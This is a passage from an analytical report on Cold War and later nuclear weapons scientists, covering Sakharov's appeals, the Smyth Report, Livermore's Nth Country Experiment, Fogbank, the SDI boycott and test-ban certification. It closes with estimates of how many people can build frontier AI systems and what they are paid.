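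Sakharov first tried to persuade the government not to test. In 1958, when the Soviet Union was about to end a pause in nuclear testing, he feared that fallout from more explosions in the atmosphere would eventually kill hundreds of thousands of people or more. In a passage from his memoirs, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he lists the alternatives he proposed. Designers would alter the devices awaiting tests so that the armed forces could deploy them untested. The government would invest in computers and in experiments that did not need a full explosion, and would drop its rule against adopting untested weapons. These changes would have reduced what the state gave up by not testing. Kurchatov took the case to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who rejected it. When Sakharov objected to another round of tests in 1961, Khrushchev told him in front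 of other officials to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then helped to design the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

In September 1962 the government planned to test two nearly identical thermonuclear devices, one from each laboratory. Sakharov thought the second test would kill people and teach the designers almost nothing. He appealed to the two men who could decide the matter, Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, and Khrushchev, Slavsky's superior. According to sakharov.space, officials secretly brought the second test forward so that he could not interfere. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. He later wrote that the lesson was "you cannot sit on two chairs at once". This account of his appeals comes mainly from his memoirs.

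Under the rule Sakharov had attacked in 1958, the government would not adopt an untested weapon, so each laboratory needed its own test to stay in the competition. This helps to explain the duplication. By asking for only one test, Sakharov could also look like a rival trying to keep the other laboratory's bomb out. If he had persuaded his own colleagues to withdraw their device, the other laboratory would still have had one to test. Resigning would not have helped either, because both bombs were already built.

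He may have had more success the following year. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says his concern about testing influenced Khrushchev and contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. His influence is hard to judge, because the United States had proposed such a ban years earlier and the missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The treaty was also a much smaller concession for the state than giving up new weapons would have been, because the laboratories could continue to test underground.

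In March 1954 Kurchatov and other leading scientists warned the leadership in a memo that a nuclear war could end all life on earth. Holloway believes the leaders understood this, but the memo may not have been the reason, since Khrushchev had already lost sleep over a briefing on the weapons the previous autumn. Neither the memo nor his own fear stopped Khrushchev from making nuclear threats over Berlin.

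### Was it terror?

In 1968 Sakharov sent an essay abroad on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, and the *New York Times* printed it in full. The authorities declared him politically unreliable that July and removed him from classified work. They had two experienced laboratories and had known how to build a full hydrogen bomb for almost 13 years, so they could easily do without the man who had done most to design the first one. His honours still gave him some protection, and he remained free to campaign for human rights until the government exiled him to Gorky in 1980.

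Monopsony and replacement explain little about the Stalin years, because people who fear prison or execution do not bargain. The police watched the scientists constantly, and Khariton, as quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, wrote that Beria "personified evil in the country's modern history". A petition like Szilard's would have been extremely dangerous. Fear kept the chance of a joint refusal, *p*, close to zero, so we cannot tell from this period how much leverage scarcity would have given physicists who were free to use it.

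Terror explains the later cases less well. By 1962 Sakharov could argue with a minister and the head of government, and he kept his job for another six years. He still could not stop a test, because he had nothing left to withhold. Fear also did not prevent Kapitsa from resigning in 1945, and Stalin let him go because Kurchatov could run the project without him. The American advisers of 1949 had no one like Beria to fear, but their government overruled them too. Scarcity protected Soviet physics and some physicists because they and the state both wanted working laboratories, but it gave the physicists no say over how the weapons were used, which they and the state disagreed about.

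## 1945–2010: how far weapons knowledge spread and successors could be trained

By 1968 the Soviet government could take Andrei Sakharov off secret work because it had other experienced designers. The argument that weapons scientists lost their influence depends on this having happened more generally, as governments learned to teach new staff what a few hundred physicists had known in 1945. How far it happened varied with the type of work. By 2010 a government with good physicists could easily produce a basic design for an atomic bomb. Designing advanced weapons, such as light thermonuclear warheads, and making the materials and parts still took years to learn. Experienced people who could judge whether a weapon would work without testing it were becoming harder to find.

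### What the Smyth Report revealed

Henry Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department, wrote the Smyth Report in the spring of 1945 while War Department guards sat outside his office. The Army released it in August. Princeton University Press then printed 60,000 copies, which sold out on the day of publication in September. The report also appeared in Russian and several other languages.

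Smyth concentrated on physics and largely left out the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy that had turned the physics into a weapon. Graham (2025) argues in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* that the government meant to mislead other countries about how to build a bomb. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who works on nuclear policy, disputed this in a letter printed with the article, writing that the information was accurate and that the book was meant to show project staff and journalists which information was still secret. His reading is more convincing, because Groves stated in the preface that the government was holding back whatever national security required. But Graham is probably right that many readers came away believing that a few physicists had made the bomb almost alone.

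Able outsiders could learn a good deal from the report. Another letter printed with Graham's article describes a group at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb. They held seminars on the physics behind the report and in 1946 submitted their own book for publication. Security concerns delayed its publication until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion.

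The Smyth Report helped foreign physicists more than it helped American employers looking for successors, because the AEC could show the secret reports to recruits it had cleared.

### The supply of physicists

The AEC first needed a supply of trained physicists to recruit from. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, calculates that the number of physics doctorates awarded annually in the United States doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years. Some of this growth was recovery from the war, when the country had trained almost no scientists, but the growth lasted. By the mid-1950s, American universities were producing as many physics doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929. The number of universities awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970. About 24,000 people completed physics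 doctorates between 1945 and 1975.

Officials came to speak of "scientific manpower" as a resource for war. In December 1950 Smyth, by then an AEC commissioner, gave a speech on "stockpiling and rationing" scientists, whom he called "tools of war". In the published text, *Scientific Manpower*, he said that the AEC and its contractors already employed as many physicists as the whole country had in 1920, but that first-class senior people were still hard to find. He estimated that a new scientist needed at least four years of special training, and often ten to fifteen years of training and experience.

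Smyth also proposed a Scientific Service Corps for scientists of military age. A civilian board could move its members between projects or send them into the armed forces, although he hoped most orders would confirm voluntary agreements. Such a corps would have reduced young scientists' ability to refuse a job long before new graduates could replace them.

Fear of the Soviet Union brought more money for training. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard, published figures that seemed to show the Soviet Union graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. DeWitt attached many caveats, but officials and journalists repeated the ratio without them. Kaiser found that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, excluding science and mathematics. In physics, the United States had a two-to-one lead.

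After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Isidor Rabi urged President Eisenhower to expand scientific training. In radio talks, Hans Bethe repeated Nicholas DeWitt's ratio of Soviet to American graduates in science and engineering without knowing where it came from. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion and paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years. Rabi and Bethe, who had both objected to the hydrogen bomb, were doing ordinary lobbying for their profession, but the additional graduates would also make each physicist easier to replace.

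Kaiser compares the growth to a speculative bubble, because hype attracted money and students until the supply bore little relation to need. Annual physics doctorates peaked at about 1,600, according to Optica, the optics society. The number fell 47 percent between 1971 and 1980 as defence and education budgets shrank. Employers outnumbered applicants at the American Institute of Physics' job placement service until the mid-1960s, but 1,053 physicists competed there for 53 jobs in 1971.

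The glut weakened physicists' bargaining position because employers had more candidates and anyone who quit had fewer places to go. Even when jobs were plentiful, universities had not been a fully independent alternative. In 1954 the military supplied 98 percent of the money for academic physics research, according to the historian Paul Forman, cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020). However, the figures for new physicists count only possible recruits. A new physics PhD could not design a warhead, and Livermore's first recruits had needed about two and a half years to produce a working bomb.

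### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 Livermore began testing how much newcomers could do without secret information. It asked two young physicists, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois, to design a nuclear weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the laboratory chose them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons.

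The National Security Archive (2025) published declassified records of Livermore's Nth Country Experiment. The physicists in the experiment could use only open literature, but they had unclassified computing and technical help. To learn the result of a test, they described the test in writing, and an intermediary passed the request to weapons designers whose names they did not know. The supervising committee also communicated with them only in writing, because its members feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

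Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The group had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and finished its final report in December 1966. The physicists could have finished sooner with the simpler type of bomb used at Hiroshima. They chose plutonium implosion because it was more efficient, offered more room for development and was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers called this a logical choice for a scientist, but said a small country's government might care more about quick results.

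In April 1967, Livermore's experts judged the design on paper in a "hypothetical test", and nobody built it. Dobson remembered James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer who edited the official summary, telling the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order as Hiroshima's. An aircraft or a truck could have carried the bomb, but it was too big for a missile.

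Officials at the later briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done this. Frank thought not, and placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But universities awarded more than 1,500 physics doctorates in 1968, so they were producing roughly 375 people of that standard every year.

The experiment left out most of what makes a bomb expensive, because the physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had factories, laboratories and plutonium. An appendix put the cost of the plutonium facilities at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other needs, including specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in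 Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012), objects to headlines about students who "built" a bomb. He has a hunch that three more advanced physicists with relevant experience and some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might do better.

The three also had help that a small country would lack, because Livermore's designers took the place of a programme of experiments. But they had none of what a government would give its own replacement staff on their first day. The American government would not even have needed a new basic design, because it had owned several since 1945. So after the war, knowing how to design a simple atomic bomb could give an American physicist hardly any leverage.

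### Why other countries' bombs did not supply successors

After the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed its weapons, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There were fewer, but that is weak evidence that the knowledge stayed scarce, because some countries with able physicists decided not to build a bomb.

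This spread made rivals more capable, but it did not give the American government substitutes for its own staff. If Los Alamos had refused a job, the AEC could not have given it to designers in Moscow or Beijing. In the formula *p* × *d* × *V*, a rival's programme leaves the replacement delay *d* unchanged but increases *V*, because each lost month does more harm in a race. This strengthens the bargaining position of staff who want better pay or safer working methods. Staff who want the government to give up a weapon gain less, because a rival also increases *C*, what the government loses by conceding. They may also be less willing to leave (a lower *p*) if they expect the rival to go ahead anyway.

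Allies are a partial exception. Frank also ran the Livermore office that helped Britain fit its submarine missiles with warheads similar to those on Polaris. With such help, the British government presumably depended less on its own designers.

### Skills that documents do not convey

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed weapons designers and concluded that much of the designers' skill had not spread at all. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argue that if all design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would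 in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and rebuilding them would be closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

In an article for The Independent, the two researchers use wartime Los Alamos as an example. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Designers also told the researchers that the computer codes that simulate explosions did not replace human judgement.

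In the briefings on the Nth Country Experiment, Frank similarly said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer.

Dobson and Selden succeeded without a designer to learn from, but their design was basic, and they wrote that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Livermore's own thermonuclear designs had succeeded only after a failed test, even with Teller there to advise. Advanced design therefore remained scarce outside the few countries that had working laboratories and could test.

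MacKenzie and Spinardi were concerned with a long halt in design. A mass walkout is the closest equivalent in a labour dispute, because when a single designer leaves, the remaining colleagues can still pass on their skills. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied the American laboratories, found that training became longer and more formal. But the laboratories also wrote more down and individual designers became more anonymous, so a laboratory depended less on any one of them.

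The idea of "uninvention" also persists in work on disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that could make disarmament hard to reverse. But anyone who tried to rebuild nuclear weapons after such a loss would know that they could be built, which the physicists of 1942 did not.

### Fogbank and the loss of production skills

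In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the American weapons programme, began work on refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The work required a classified material called Fogbank. The government had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

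*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that the NNSA recognised the risk at the start and planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules, and the NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although staff on an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

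In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The overrun was $69 million, including $22 million to solve the production problems and $23 million for a substitute material. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the wait.

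The auditors mostly blamed management, and noted that the factory's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thinks the NNSA managed production badly. The overrun was only about 2 percent of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. But the NNSA had to relearn the process because the skills had been lost. It had allowed two years for that, and the first warhead was ready about two and a half years after the factory opened.

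The Fogbank case shows that production staff could be as hard to replace as designers, although few people outside the plant would have known who they were. The people who knew how to make Fogbank had left without making any demands, so the case doesn't show what the government would have conceded to keep them. They might still have had little leverage in the 2000s, because the Navy could keep its old warheads in service while it waited.

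### Confidence without tests

Until the United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in 1992, Los Alamos could have tested a warhead containing the substitute for Fogbank. In 2000 its computer models were not good enough to show that the substitute would behave like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank, which had a record of successful tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough for the NNSA to try again. Los Alamos expected to certify by the end of 2009 that the substitute would work.

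Better computers therefore reduced the need for tests, but people still had to decide whether to trust the results. Gusterson describes design teams who worried that even a new epoxy glue might stop an ageing weapon from working. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that senior managers at both laboratories said the weapons' reliability ultimately rested on expert judgement.

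Few of the experts had taken a weapon from an idea to deployment. In 2005 Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, said that those still at the laboratories "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. He added that most of the designers among them could retire the next day. Brooks had some reason to stress the shortage, since his agency wanted to design a replacement warhead. But each year without a new weapon left fewer people with that experience.

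The laboratories used supercomputers and underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion to recruit and train a new generation. It was harder to judge whether the newcomers were good enough. In the 1950s, Livermore's recruits knew within seconds of a test whether their design worked. After 1992, without tests, officials had to rely largely on the veterans' opinion of their successors, and scientists could use that dependence in the debate over a permanent test ban.

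## 1973–2025: boycotts, certification and what leverage the experts kept

Scientists could still advise the government after it stopped depending on any one of them to build weapons. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave them a place in the White House by creating the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes how its members used their access to argue for a test ban. Jerome Wiesner, who was close to President Kennedy, played a key part in getting the partial ban ratified in 1963.

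### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

Relations soured over two projects, an antiballistic missile (ABM) system and a supersonic airliner. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served on PSAC, argued in *Scientific American* that cheap decoys could overwhelm the ABM system. Garwin then lobbied senators against it. In 1970 he told Congress that the airliner was wasteful, and revealed that PSAC had reviewed the project and reached conclusions that conflicted with President Nixon's support for it. James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, thought PSAC members who could not support a president's policies should resign. But Killian and the three other former science advisers testified against Nixon's version of the ABM system that year.

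In early 1973 Nixon abolished the committee and moved some of the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, as Primack and von Hippel (1974) recount in *Advice and Dissent*. Stever (2002) confirms in *In War and Peace* that the advisers' public opposition was an immediate reason. Wiesner said at the time that the change only recognised the existing situation. One official in Nixon's science office recalled that the White House sent recommendations back for reworking if they left out the option the president wanted. Nixon had already stopped using the committee's advice, so he lost very little by closing it.

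The advisers did better with Congress, where they could testify without a seat on a committee. Bridger gives their unity and technical arguments much of the credit for the opposition in Congress that preceded the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But they were convincing partly because they had seen secret work as insiders. A president who closes an advisory committee can keep new people from gaining that experience, though its former members still have it. Garwin later chaired a State Department advisory board on arms control. He told the Union of Concerned Scientists, for *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*, that the George W. Bush administration dismissed all the board's members.

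President Reagan's administration did not consult the White House Science Council before he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. SDI, which critics called "Star Wars", was a research programme for defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. John Bardeen, who had won two Nobel Prizes in physics, resigned from the council because he saw no point in advising a government that made such a decision without asking. Edward Teller had been meeting Reagan's officials since 1981 to promote missile defence, so the administration already had a famous physicist on its side.

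### The boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university scientists, and physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. They called the programme ill conceived and dangerous. They also argued that researchers who took part would lend it their institution's name while its managers were seeking prestigious universities to increase its support in Congress.

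By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At the 20 highest-ranked departments, 57 percent of the faculty signed. Of the cases covered so far in this report, this was the largest organised refusal of weapons work by American physicists, far larger than Szilard's petition.

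The first Cornell version, quoted in Physics Today, had stated that both the programme and its political acceptance depended "crucially" on the participation of individual scientists. The claim about the programme turned out to be weak. An SDI spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*) that the office's university division had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 percent of them. If half the applicants had withdrawn, the division would still have had five proposals for every one it could pay for. The spokesman had an interest in making the boycott look harmless, and many of the proposals may have been poor. But Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the boycott's organisers, conceded that there were "lots of people still willing to work on it".

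Most of the work did not depend on the signers. The main contractors included Livermore, Los Alamos, Lockheed and General Electric, and an SDI official said that very little of the research was basic science. Physics Today reported that by the autumn of 1985 between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts. Staff at industrial and government laboratories had more work to withhold, but they had little control over where their funding came from, and for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Scientists at those laboratories instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

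Many professors probably gave up little by signing the pledge, because they had no SDI money. Signing still carried some risk. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, had told senators in July 1985 that he was not interested in funding places where someone outspokenly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, who had deep concerns about the programme's goals, urged caution about pressing colleagues to refuse its money (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*).

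In a poll of 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership, respondents opposed deploying an SDI system by 62 to 23 percent but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. Most physicists could therefore agree with the organisers about SDI without supporting a boycott of research. University scientists who signed the pledge were mostly refusing to do basic research, the part of the programme their profession found least objectionable.

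John Kogut, who started the Illinois petition, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign "has convinced many members of Congress" that SDI was dangerous. Congress did cut the administration's requests. It granted about $2.7 billion of the $3.7 billion requested for fiscal 1986 and, according to Physics Today, $3.5 billion of the $5.35 billion requested for 1987. The cut grew from about 27 percent to about 35 percent as signatures accumulated, but the request had also grown by nearly half. Congress was still increasing the programme's funding, and the Defense Department's SDI funds rose from $1.0 billion in 1984 to $3.2 billion in 1987, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The rapid growth ended only in 1988, when congressional negotiators limited the next year's increase to 3 percent (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)).

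Legislators also had reasons for cutting SDI that had nothing to do with the boycott. In April 1985, before anyone had signed the pledge, Representative Norman Dicks called SDI a prime target for reducing the budget deficit because it had spent so little of its existing funds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* attributes the later cuts to expert studies that cast doubt on the technology and to anger at how the administration had reinterpreted the ABM treaty. Scientists wrote those studies, so they probably influenced the budget, but mainly by persuading legislators that the system would not work.

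The boycott may have added to that persuasion. The SDI office could find other people to do the research, but it had no substitute for the endorsement of Steven Weinberg or the leading physics departments. The presidents of MIT and Caltech objected publicly when the Pentagon seemed to use their universities' names. But supporters of a programme can usually find some prominent scientists to back it. A group formed to defend SDI had about 90 scientists, including John Wheeler, who had recruited physicists for the hydrogen bomb 35 years earlier.

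### Laboratory directors and the test ban

In 1995 President Clinton decided to make the halt in American testing permanent through a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. He made the laboratories' judgement part of the policy. Every year the laboratories examine weapons from the stockpile, test their parts without a nuclear explosion, and compare the results with computer models and data from old tests. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia then report to the secretaries of energy and defense, who advise the president. Clinton said that if the secretaries could no longer certify a weapon essential to deterrence, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing.

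This procedure gave a director something to withhold even after every weapon in the stockpile had been finished. In the formula *p* × *d* × *V*, staff cause a loss by delaying work. A director who declined to vouch for a submarine warhead would cause one at once, because the president would have to test it, rebuild it or rely on a weapon that might fail. Dismissing the director would do little good, because the successor would depend on the same staff and data, and senators could ask the dismissed director to explain. The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos helped the government less in certification than in design, because each laboratory knew most about the warheads it had developed.

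Senators on both sides sought the directors' views. In 1997 Senator Jon Kyl sent questions about the treaty to the heads of Livermore and Los Alamos, whose answers appear in *Senate Hearing 105-267*. On October 7, 1999, the three directors testified with Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who based much of his case for the treaty on *stockpile stewardship*, a programme that uses supercomputers, powerful lasers and other experiments to assess weapons without exploding them. One scientist compared the assessments to medical "checkups" (Ellis, 1999, *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions*).

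The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 doubters in a full Senate could defeat it. In *Senate Floor Speech*, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison cited the answer "I just don't know" and told colleagues that being unsure was not good enough for a permanent treaty. She also quoted six former defense secretaries, who wrote that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline over the coming decades. Another senator found the stewardship programme "reasonably effective" and thought a ban was still the better risk. An honest expert who said that the weapons worked now, but that nobody could guarantee the same in thirty years, therefore helped the opponents more than the supporters. On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

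It is hard to say how many of those votes the laboratories influenced, because senators also argued about whether the United States could detect cheating, and most of them voted with their party. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000) calls stewardship the subtext of the defeat but says that the debate hardly touched on it. Experts outside the government again disagreed with one another. The record of another 1999 U.S. Senate hearing includes opposition from former laboratory directors and a letter of support from Nobel laureates in physics. The laboratories had more influence over the terms on which Clinton sought the treaty than over the vote.

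They also gained a great deal. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes stewardship as one of the most expensive and ambitious science projects in American history. It gave the laboratories some of the world's fastest computers, and Livermore was building the world's largest laser. The programme survived the treaty's defeat because the government was still not testing. The directors could not have answered the question put to them every year without some programme of this kind, so they would have asked for it whether they were honest or calculating. The money therefore does not show that they traded their support for it.

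The directors owed this influence to their offices. A new director gained it on the first day, while even a distinguished designer lost any part in the assessment on leaving the laboratory. The office also came with institutional interests. In 1999 Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, testified to the Senate about the prospects of stewardship, a programme that paid many of his staff. He introduced his laboratory as a principal participant in it (Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*). A laboratory in that position benefits most from reporting that the weapons are sound for now and will stay so if Congress keeps funding the work. The incentive is difficult to detect because such a report may also be true.

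Scientists who object to a weapon on moral grounds can do very little with this power, because the assessment covers whether the weapon works and is safe, not whether the country should have it. A dissenter could exaggerate a technical doubt, but the government would probably respond by testing the weapon or building a new one. Certification does give the laboratories indirect influence over deployment, since the armed forces are unlikely to rely on a warhead that its designers will not vouch for. It gives them no influence over when the president uses certified warheads.

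### The dismissals of February 2025

On February 13, 2025, the Trump administration dismissed staff of the NNSA, the agency that runs the weapons programme, as part of a drive to shrink the federal workforce. The agency had about 2,000 federal employees, who oversaw more than 55,000 contractors at the laboratories and plants. Managers had 200 characters to explain why each recent recruit's job mattered, according to NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025), and the administration refused most of the exemptions they requested. Late on February 14, the agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, rescinded nearly all the dismissals.

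Officials told the Associated Press that the agency had laid off up to 350 people, while the Department of Energy said fewer than 50 (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers in DOGE* (2025)). In a letter to Senator Edward Markey a week later, NNSA (2025) counted 177 termination notices, 150 of which it had withdrawn. Much of the gap may come from people who heard that they had lost their jobs but never received a written notice, as happened to some of those NPR interviewed.

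The department described the jobs as mainly administrative and clerical. That was fair for most of the 27 people whose dismissals stood, a group that included ten programme analysts, two public affairs specialists and two engineers. It was less accurate for the larger group originally dismissed, some of whom checked emergency plans at the Texas plant that stores dismantled warheads, while others worked to keep weapons material away from terrorists. Many held the department's highest security clearance. Fortune (2025) reported that clearances and training for such positions could take 18 months or longer.

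Fortune also described the dismissed employees as responsible for designing the weapons, but the designers work for the contractors that run the laboratories, which the department said were exempt. The episode therefore doesn't show how replaceable designers are. It does suggest that an employer can misjudge *d* badly when the people ordering dismissals don't know what the staff do. The quick reversal is weaker evidence of a long replacement delay than it looks, because nobody had time to observe a delay. Members of Congress complained to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, and he may have been responding to them as much as to any estimate of the harm. The employees had made no threats or demands, and they got back only the jobs they had held before.

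More people left by choice. Over 130 accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign, including at least 27 engineers and five physicists or other scientists, according to The New York Times' *DOGE cuts reach key nuclear scientists, bomb engineers and safety experts*. Former officials said that even a junior employee could take a year to train, and that those who left suddenly had no time to prepare successors. The agency's office at Los Alamos was down to 76 people, although it had the budget for 97. NNSA told Markey that the risks were manageable. That October, during a government shutdown, it began furloughing 1,400 staff (Daly 2025, *Latest federal workers to get furloughed*).

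The agency denied some groups the resignation offer because they were too hard to replace. The largest group was the 374 federal agents who transport nuclear weapons and materials by road. Corey Hinderstein, a former deputy administrator, said it is hard to find people who have the skills to defend a nuclear weapon and are also willing to be long-haul truckers.

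## 2012–2026: how many people can build a frontier AI system

AI researchers started from a stronger position than American weapons designers of the 1950s, who had nowhere else in the country to practise if they left the laboratories. In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI, on two graphics chips that anyone could buy. They formed a company with no product, several technology firms bid for it, and Google bought it for $44 million. Many thousands of people have since learned the same methods, but it is less clear how many could replace the staff of a *frontier AI laboratory*, an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

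### Thousands, or about a hundred

In 2020 Belfield collected estimates of the worldwide pool of AI talent that ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. The low figure, from the company Element AI, counted people who had published at leading conferences in 2018. The high one, from Tencent, included practitioners as well as researchers. The National Security Policy Center (2026) describes a narrower count from 2025, which followed 4,622 people who had published at top AI conferences the previous year. By that measure, 38 percent of top researchers were Chinese, up from 29 percent in 2020. American laboratories' ability to replace their researchers therefore depends partly on whether foreigners can and want to come to the United States.

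The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. Google credited 1,135 contributors on the report for a single model, Gemini 1.5. The treaty's commentary also cites David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon and thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power. An "accomplished AI technologist" quoted in Brookings' *Researchers United?* said that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The figures of 150 and 100 are insiders' guesses, and Brookings adds that the group of 100 had already grown.

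The leading AI companies may well have fewer research staff than the Manhattan Project, which employed between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists. AI has the larger pool only if one counts people outside those companies. Element AI found almost as many published AI researchers in one year as American universities produced physics doctorates in the thirty years after 1945. The core technical groups are closer in size. The Theoretical Division at Los Alamos had 22 scientists at the start of 1950 and more than 50 by 1954, while 100 to 150 people might lead a large training run.

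The comparison is rough because the wartime figure includes chemists and metallurgists who worked on materials, while AI laboratories buy their chips from companies whose engineers are not counted. The 5,000 AI researchers also work for competing companies, which can hire from one another and from most of the world. The AEC could hire only people it would clear for secret work.

Employers cause some of the shortage of people who have led a very large training run. There have been few such runs, and a company will not entrust hundreds of millions of dollars of computing to someone who has never managed one. A laboratory that wanted successors could first put deputies in charge of smaller runs. It would have to accept some expensive mistakes, as the AEC did with Livermore's first tests.

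In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for unused talent in 403 consulting firms with 3.27 million employees. From résumés, they estimated that about 1,100 employees could do technical machine-learning research, with an 80 percent interval of roughly 250 to 3,200. The method has obvious flaws, since it found only nine such researchers among the 2,000 employees of Anthropic, a frontier laboratory. In a more informative practical test, eight firms, not all from the sample, spent three days adding a method for removing knowledge from a model to an existing codebase, and three scored above 90 percent. But even highly competent firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior researcher, to choose the goals and direct the research. It is therefore easier to find people who can carry out a well-defined task than people who can decide which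 tasks are worth doing.

### A large pool and extreme pay

Belfield quotes a newspaper report that in 2018 AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and top names received millions. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but junior pay seems to have changed little in eight years.

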